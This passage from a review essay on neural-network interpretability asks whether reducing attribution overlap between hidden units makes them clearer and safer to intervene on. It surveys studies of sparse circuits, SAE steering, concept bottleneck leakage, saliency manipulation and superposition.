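Another result from the same study suggests that what the person sees may matter. In recordings from a face-processing area of the macaque brain, neurons that corresponded closely to single units of a disentangled VAE were easier to interpret from their top images. But Crabbé and van der Schaar found that saliency maps on dSprites became more alike as the pressure to disentangle rose, and concluded that disentanglement might be the wrong approach for identifying units from their maps. A unit could therefore be clear from its top examples and still have a map that looks like its neighbours'.

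Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which left fewer connections between units. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

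This experiment varied how many connections each unit has, which is closer to specialisation than to overlap. One of the circuits is a counterexample to the idea that readable units need separate inputs. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using two units that depend on the same two opening marks. One unit is positive for both marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it detects which kind of mark opened the string. Like A and B, these units are a sum and a difference of the same two inputs, and both are easy to understand.

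Gao and colleagues also used their account of another circuit to predict that the full model would fail on longer lists. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so a longer list should weaken the signal. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability failed too. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label. However, the group chose the circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run.

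Ordinary language models may not need such drastic changes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. About 200 ordinary hidden units accounted for almost all of this behaviour, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies had often measured the output of a block of units, where each number is a mixture of many units. Measuring the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

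In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The group found 257 relevant units and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the units for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

Researchers can therefore find readable units without first removing overlap, though the selection of 23 units from 257 suggests that many are less clear. Arora and colleagues didn't measure how much the units overlapped, so their result can't show whether less overlap would have helped. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

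To address this problem, the same group's *ADAG* (2026) computes an attribution profile for each unit, clusters the units and describes each cluster automatically. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) similarly summarised image classifiers. ResNet-34 gives about 8,000 maps for one photograph, one per unit, and the study compressed the strongest of these into ten. The ten maps matched the markings that experts use to tell similar birds apart almost as well as the larger set did. This kind of compression relies on overlap, because hundreds of maps with nothing in common can't be reduced to ten without losing most of them.

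### Two concepts in the same place

The main objection to the claim is that separate concepts often share inputs, as a bar's centre and length do. In the photographs that Bau and colleagues used, a pixel on a black cat's leg has three labels: "cat", "leg" and "black". Perfect detectors for the three concepts could all depend on that pixel. A unit that detects black wherever it occurs has to share pixels with the units that detect black objects. A penalty on overlap would push the network to detect colour in one part of the picture and shape in another, which would not make either unit easier to interpret.

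This objection is weaker for tabular data, because a column such as blood pressure means the same thing on every row, whereas a pixel can belong to a cat in one photograph and a car in the next. If a unit depends only on the blood-pressure column, the column's name largely describes the unit. Makhija and colleagues call concepts of this kind inherently interpretable, and in their tabular experiment each concept is a threshold on one column.

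But these concepts would be clear even if they overlapped, because each depends on a single column. Concepts for low and high blood pressure, for example, would overlap completely, and both would be clear.

Tabular data has cases similar to the black cat example. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, and a common estimate of body surface area is proportional to the square root of height times weight. Units for the two would overlap completely because both depend on height and weight, yet both concepts are familiar to doctors.

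Overlap is still useful for comparing units in a table. If two units share no columns, their column names are enough to tell them apart. If they share all their columns, one also needs the signs and sizes of the attributions, and sometimes the formula. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* proposes a measure, based on information theory, of how selectively a unit in a tabular model responds to a single concept. One could use this measure to test whether units with less overlap are clearer.

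### A test that would settle the question

A good test needs networks trained with neither penalty, with each penalty alone, and with both, and Jeffares and colleagues have already trained all four. Scoring the readability of units from each version would help to separate the effect of less overlap from the effect of fewer inputs, provided that the versions predict about equally well. Orthogonalisation alone might still change how many inputs a unit depends on, so the fairest comparison would be between units with similar numbers of inputs but different amounts of overlap.

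The score shouldn't depend on the opinion of whoever trained the network. Klindt and colleagues checked their automated method against earlier experiments with people, and those experiments are a good model for the test. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. A test for tabular data could show rows instead of images. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and about 1,250 independent answers for each version compared would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%. That is affordable, since the earlier experiments cost about $12,000. The automated method is cheaper, but it agreed with people only moderately well, and mainly in early layers.

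A second task should ask people to match several descriptions to several units, because low overlap could help them tell units apart without helping them understand any one unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers a framework for testing the descriptions themselves. In this framework a unit can be any single number computed from the input, so the same test would also work for combinations of units.

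No one appears to have published such a test on overlap. The closest work is *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) compared two small language models with the same architecture, one with about 98% of its weights at zero. They set one non-zero weight at a time to zero and found the words where this changed the model's predictions most. A second language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, and they kept the best one. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

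On the text used to write the rules, 21.4% of the sampled weights passed in the sparse model and 13.2% in the dense one. When the rules had to work reliably across ten new samples of text, only 9.6% and 1.5% passed. The relative gap between the models was much wider on new text, which is a good reason to test any description on examples its author hasn't seen.

This is good evidence that sparse connections make individual weights easier to interpret, although single weights in the dense model also had smaller effects, which are harder to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not vary overlap, and they scored weights rather than units. But one could run the same procedure on the four versions of a TANGOS network, switching off a whole hidden unit instead of a weight.

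## Whether less overlap makes a unit safer to rely on

Someone relies on a hidden unit when they act on a belief about what it represents. For example, an engineer might switch off a unit that supposedly detects a watermark, or a doctor might trust one that supposedly tracks blood pressure.

There are three ways to test such a belief. Suppose unit A is described as the sum of x1 and x2. If the description is true of the network, changing x3 or x4 won't change A. If A is safe to intervene on, setting it to zero will affect the output as though x1 + x2 had fallen to zero, and will affect nothing else. Both results should also hold on new data, such as patients from a different hospital.

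Nobody seems to have run these tests on networks that differ only in attribution overlap, so the best evidence comes from experiments that changed a closely related property.

### Lower scores, same dependence

TANGOS penalises gradients at the training examples, so a network can lower the penalty by making its units flat there. The smoking unit described earlier, for example, would add nothing to either term of the penalty.

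This is harder with continuous inputs, but still possible. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0.2 to 0.3, and another's rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8. Each unit has a slope of 10 on a tenth of the examples, so its average slope is 1, the same as if its output had risen steadily over the whole range. The specialisation term is therefore no lower. But the two units, like B and its mirror image, never have a nonzero gradient on the same example, so their average overlap is zero.

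The closest experiment on how much this matters in practice is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) penalised the attributions of a network's output instead of those of its hidden units. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut that usually revealed the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background or a colour cast. They trained some networks with a penalty on gradients outside the clothing, or with a reward for attribution maps that matched its outline.

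These methods raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the clothing alone, which doesn't constrain the maps, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The maps improved most clearly with gradient-based attribution and less when Dembinsky and colleagues measured attribution by covering parts of the image, so part of what the penalty improved was the measurement.

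It is also possible to mislead attribution methods on purpose. The function A + 0.001 × sin(10,000 × x4) never differs from A by more than 0.001, but its gradient with respect to x4 can be as large as 10. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) exploits the same gap between a function and its slope. It merges a language model with a second network that has large gradients on irrelevant words but hardly affects the predictions. Plain gradients then pointed mostly to those words. (In the example with the sine, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give x4 a score of at most 0.001, provided it used enough steps.)

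Gradient times input has a different weakness. If we add 10 to every recorded value of x1 and subtract 10 inside A to compensate, A's output doesn't change, but where x1 was originally 3, its score rises from 3 to 13. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) used a hand-drawn cat as the added constant and got a misleading map from a network whose predictions hadn't changed.

Even without manipulating the network, a tiny change to the input can remove the overlap between two units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that a ReLU network's output changes continuously while its gradients jump. In the example network, moving x1 from 2.01 to 1.99 with x2 at 2 lowers B by only 0.01, but B's gradient goes from (1, −1) to zero, so its overlap with A disappears.

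A better check is to hold the inputs in a unit's supposed support fixed, replace all the others with values from another row of the data, and record how much the unit's activation changes. The smoking unit's would go from 0 to 1. Replacing many inputs at once can reveal dependence that ablating one input at a time misses. The swaps can create impossible patients, so one should also check that a large change occurs with plausible ones. Dembinsky and colleagues did something similar by testing their networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut.

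### Separate features, joint effects

Knowing what a unit depends on isn't enough to predict what will happen if we change it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It used about 380,000 sentences generated from a grammar, so that each had a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

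The features looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most helped predict only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over several features. A classifier generally gained little from using more than about ten.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they took the feature that correlated most with that value and set the feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed.

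They defined *selectivity* as the change in the intended value divided by the total change in the values of the other three concepts. *Independence* compares the same intended change with the total change that this value undergoes when someone steers the features for other concepts. A feature that moved everything equally would have a selectivity between 1/9 and 1/7, depending on the concept, and a perfect feature's would be infinite. These are the averages when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the SAEs' training data:

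| Type of SAE | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Steering pushed the intended concept in the right direction, and by more than chance. But the average independence scores were all below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The best individual features did better, with scores as high as 1.67. Choosing features by their gradients instead of their correlations made steering slightly less selective.

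When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of 0.98 to 1.00), so the side effects didn't come from the features interfering with one another. They conclude that a lack of interaction between two circuits or subspaces isn't enough to show that they function independently, and suggest that circuit overlap may be a poor proxy for independence.

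The example network shows how this can happen. A and C share no inputs. Suppose the next layer computes two outputs, y = A + ½C and z = ½A + C. Raising A by 2 raises y by 2 and z by 1. Raising C by 2 raises y by 1 and z by 2. Raising both by 2 raises each output by 3, the sum of the separate effects, but neither unit can change one output alone. This is because the effects of steering depend on a unit's outgoing connections, and attribution overlap describes only the incoming ones.

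Two units can also overlap completely and still affect separate outputs, as A and B do if y = A and z = B. If a later unit computes ReLU(A + C − 7), the effects of A and C are not even additive. When A is 4 and C is 2, raising either one by 1 leaves the later unit at 0, but raising both by 1 turns it on.

The study covers only four simple concepts in artificial sentences, and it mostly measures what classifiers detect in the last layer instead of what the models write. It also didn't measure which inputs the features share. Still, it is a strong counterexample to the idea that separate representations can be changed separately. DUNE's subunits had the same problem, because removing one object from a caption also removed many others.

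### Orthogonal concept directions

Results are more encouraging when researchers know which concepts they want to separate. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) works with concept directions, which point in activation space from examples without a concept to examples with it. In photographs of celebrities, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because the two often occur together. The method adjusts all the directions at once and penalizes each pair by twice the square of the cosine of the angle between them.

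If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, subtracting 5 units along one lowers the activations' score along the other by 5 × 0.6 = 3. If they are orthogonal (cosine 0), the second score doesn't change. This is only true of scores along those two directions in that layer. Later units may respond to other directions, so orthogonality alone can't rule out the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found.

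The directions became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 passes of training, and on average they identified their concepts only slightly less well. Identification improved for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and worsened for others, such as "young". When the penalty was too strong, the directions stayed orthogonal but no longer matched the concepts.

Erogullari and colleagues also drew heatmaps before and after reducing the overlap. At first, the map for blond hair showed negative relevance on neckties, and the map for neckties showed negative relevance on blond hair. Afterwards, the relevance in each map was much more confined to the region of its own concept. They show only four pairs of concepts, but a controlled test supports the result.

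In that test, 40% of the training photographs of blond people had a timestamp, compared with 0.5% of the others. A white box appeared in half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The classifier learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction helped only slightly on test images with timestamps and made results considerably worse on clean images. Subtracting the orthogonal direction worked well on both, and more of its heatmap fell on the timestamp.

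This is good evidence that a more carefully chosen direction makes an intervention safer. But the researchers changed where they intervened and left the network's weights the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's own units became more reliable.

### Concept units that depend on the wrong pixels

Nobody knows in advance what most hidden units should depend on, but concept bottleneck models are an exception. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines them as networks with a layer in which each unit learns to predict a concept that people have labelled, such as bone spurs on an X-ray. The final answer depends on the input only through that layer. A user can correct a wrong unit and see the answer change.

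Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew saliency maps for concept units in networks trained to identify birds. The unit for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour didn't depend on the leg. This is because every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so anything that identified the species also predicted its leg colour.

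They also trained networks to grade arthritis from X-rays using only one concept unit. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. When the whole network was trained together, its error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, so the unit must have carried information about the grade beyond the concept it was named after.

This surplus is called *leakage*. Suppose a unit for black wings is 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both values mean "yes", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a user corrects the unit to 1, that information is lost. This is why a correct intervention can make the final answer worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training each unit to carry only information about its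 own concept.

Ruling out all leakage may be too strict. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. If no one has labelled "scales", for example, a network without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. He argues that a network with leakage can still respond properly to corrections if its training includes cases in which all the concepts have their true values. This is a reasonable defence of relying on the network's final answer, but someone who relies on one unit's value still needs to know what other information it contains.

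Measuring overlap might have exposed some of these problems. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that, in networks trained on birds, the maps for several concepts highlighted the same features, such as the bird's eye. It warned that any one map could look convincing by itself. High overlap between units for wings and legs is therefore a good reason for suspicion.

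Low overlap doesn't by itself make a unit safe to rely on. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared chest X-ray networks trained with two kinds of labels. The concept units had nearly identical maps when all images of a class shared the same concept labels. The maps were distinct when each image had its own labels, but for a number of concepts they still fell outside the regions experts had marked.

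In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the inputs directly. Their simplest images had a square or a triangle at each of several positions, chosen independently, so no shape could be predicted from the others. Networks with seven layers identified every shape correctly, but an optimiser could still change a unit's prediction for its shape by more than 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, by altering only pixels away from that shape.

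Those altered images were unlike anything in the training data, so the result shows what can happen under attack more than what usually happens. In a milder test, Raman and colleagues compared real images that had the same value for one concept and different values for others. The prediction changed much less when the training data was more varied. On the simple shapes, the largest change was only 0.06 once training covered half of the possible combinations.

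They also blacked out parts of photographs. Covering the part of a bird that a concept referred to changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. With a tail covered, a network could still predict the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. The gap was wider for household objects, at 0.144 against 0.095. The tests can also disagree. On the simple shapes, a newer design lowered the score under attack from 1.00 to 0.72, but covering an unrelated shape changed the prediction by 0.355, up from 0.052.

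### When correlations change

Inferring a tail's colour from the head fails when a bird has an unusual tail. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such a correlation breaks. They trained agents to control simulated objects, such as a cart with a pole, from images. Each object came in two versions that needed different handling, for example because the poles differed in length. During training, one version was blue 95% of the time and the other was green 95% of the time. The researchers then reversed the colours.

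Many methods for separating units require them to be statistically independent. That can't work here, because units for colour and pole length should be correlated in this data. One such method failed when the colours changed. Dunion and colleagues instead required that a unit carry no extra information about the others once its own previous value and the agent's previous action were known.

After the correlation changed, and before any further training, this raised the agents' scores by an average of 77% across all tasks. On 216 new cart colours, the average score rose from 220 to 692. Some of that gain probably comes from better control in general, since the score on the best colour also rose, from 589 to 834. In example saliency maps, a single unit of the ordinary network responds to several parts of the image, while a unit in the new network responds mainly to the pole.

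This is the best evidence that separating units can help on new data. But the method reduced shared *information*, and the maps are only illustrations, so we can't credit the gain to lower attribution overlap.

When two factors are perfectly correlated in the training data, no such method can use the data to separate them. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, trained a disentangled VAE on digits whose colour always matched the digit. One latent unit encoded both, and the classifier relied almost entirely on that unit. Separated units still helped to *find* shortcuts. On retina scans, an ordinary saliency map suggested that a classifier was using the cropped edges of the image, which can identify a patient, but the units that encoded those edges had little influence on the prediction.

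### What sharing inputs protects against

Penalising overlap has a drawback if it removes useful redundancy. For example, ten units could measure the temperature of a 20-degree room that contains ten thermometers. If each unit uses its own thermometer and one thermometer fails and reads 0, one unit is completely wrong and nine are right. If every unit averages all ten thermometers, the same failure makes every unit output 18.

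Which is safer depends on how the network combines the units. An output that averages them is 18 degrees in both cases. An output that takes the median is 20 with separate inputs and 18 with shared ones, so separate inputs make the fault easier to contain. But shared inputs are much safer for anyone who relies on a single unit, because that unit is off by 2 degrees, while with separate inputs it could be the one that is off by 20. Averaging the inputs also reduces ordinary measurement noise, by a factor of about three if the ten errors are independent. The worst case is a network that uses one thermometer and ignores the rest, which a penalty on the number of inputs can encourage.

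Using the rest of the bird helps keep the prediction correct when the tail is covered but makes it wrong when the tail is unusual.

One hypothesis is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, because concepts with overlapping directions interfere. If so, training on inputs altered this way should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features in each layer.

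Training on adversarial examples increased the number of features when there were two classes, up to doubling it, but often reduced it when there were ten, by as much as 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a wide ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases. Bereska and colleagues stress that they haven't established whether either causes the other.

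Their result also can't replace a test of attribution overlap, because dropout reduced superposition in their experiments but made units' attributions more alike on the weather data.
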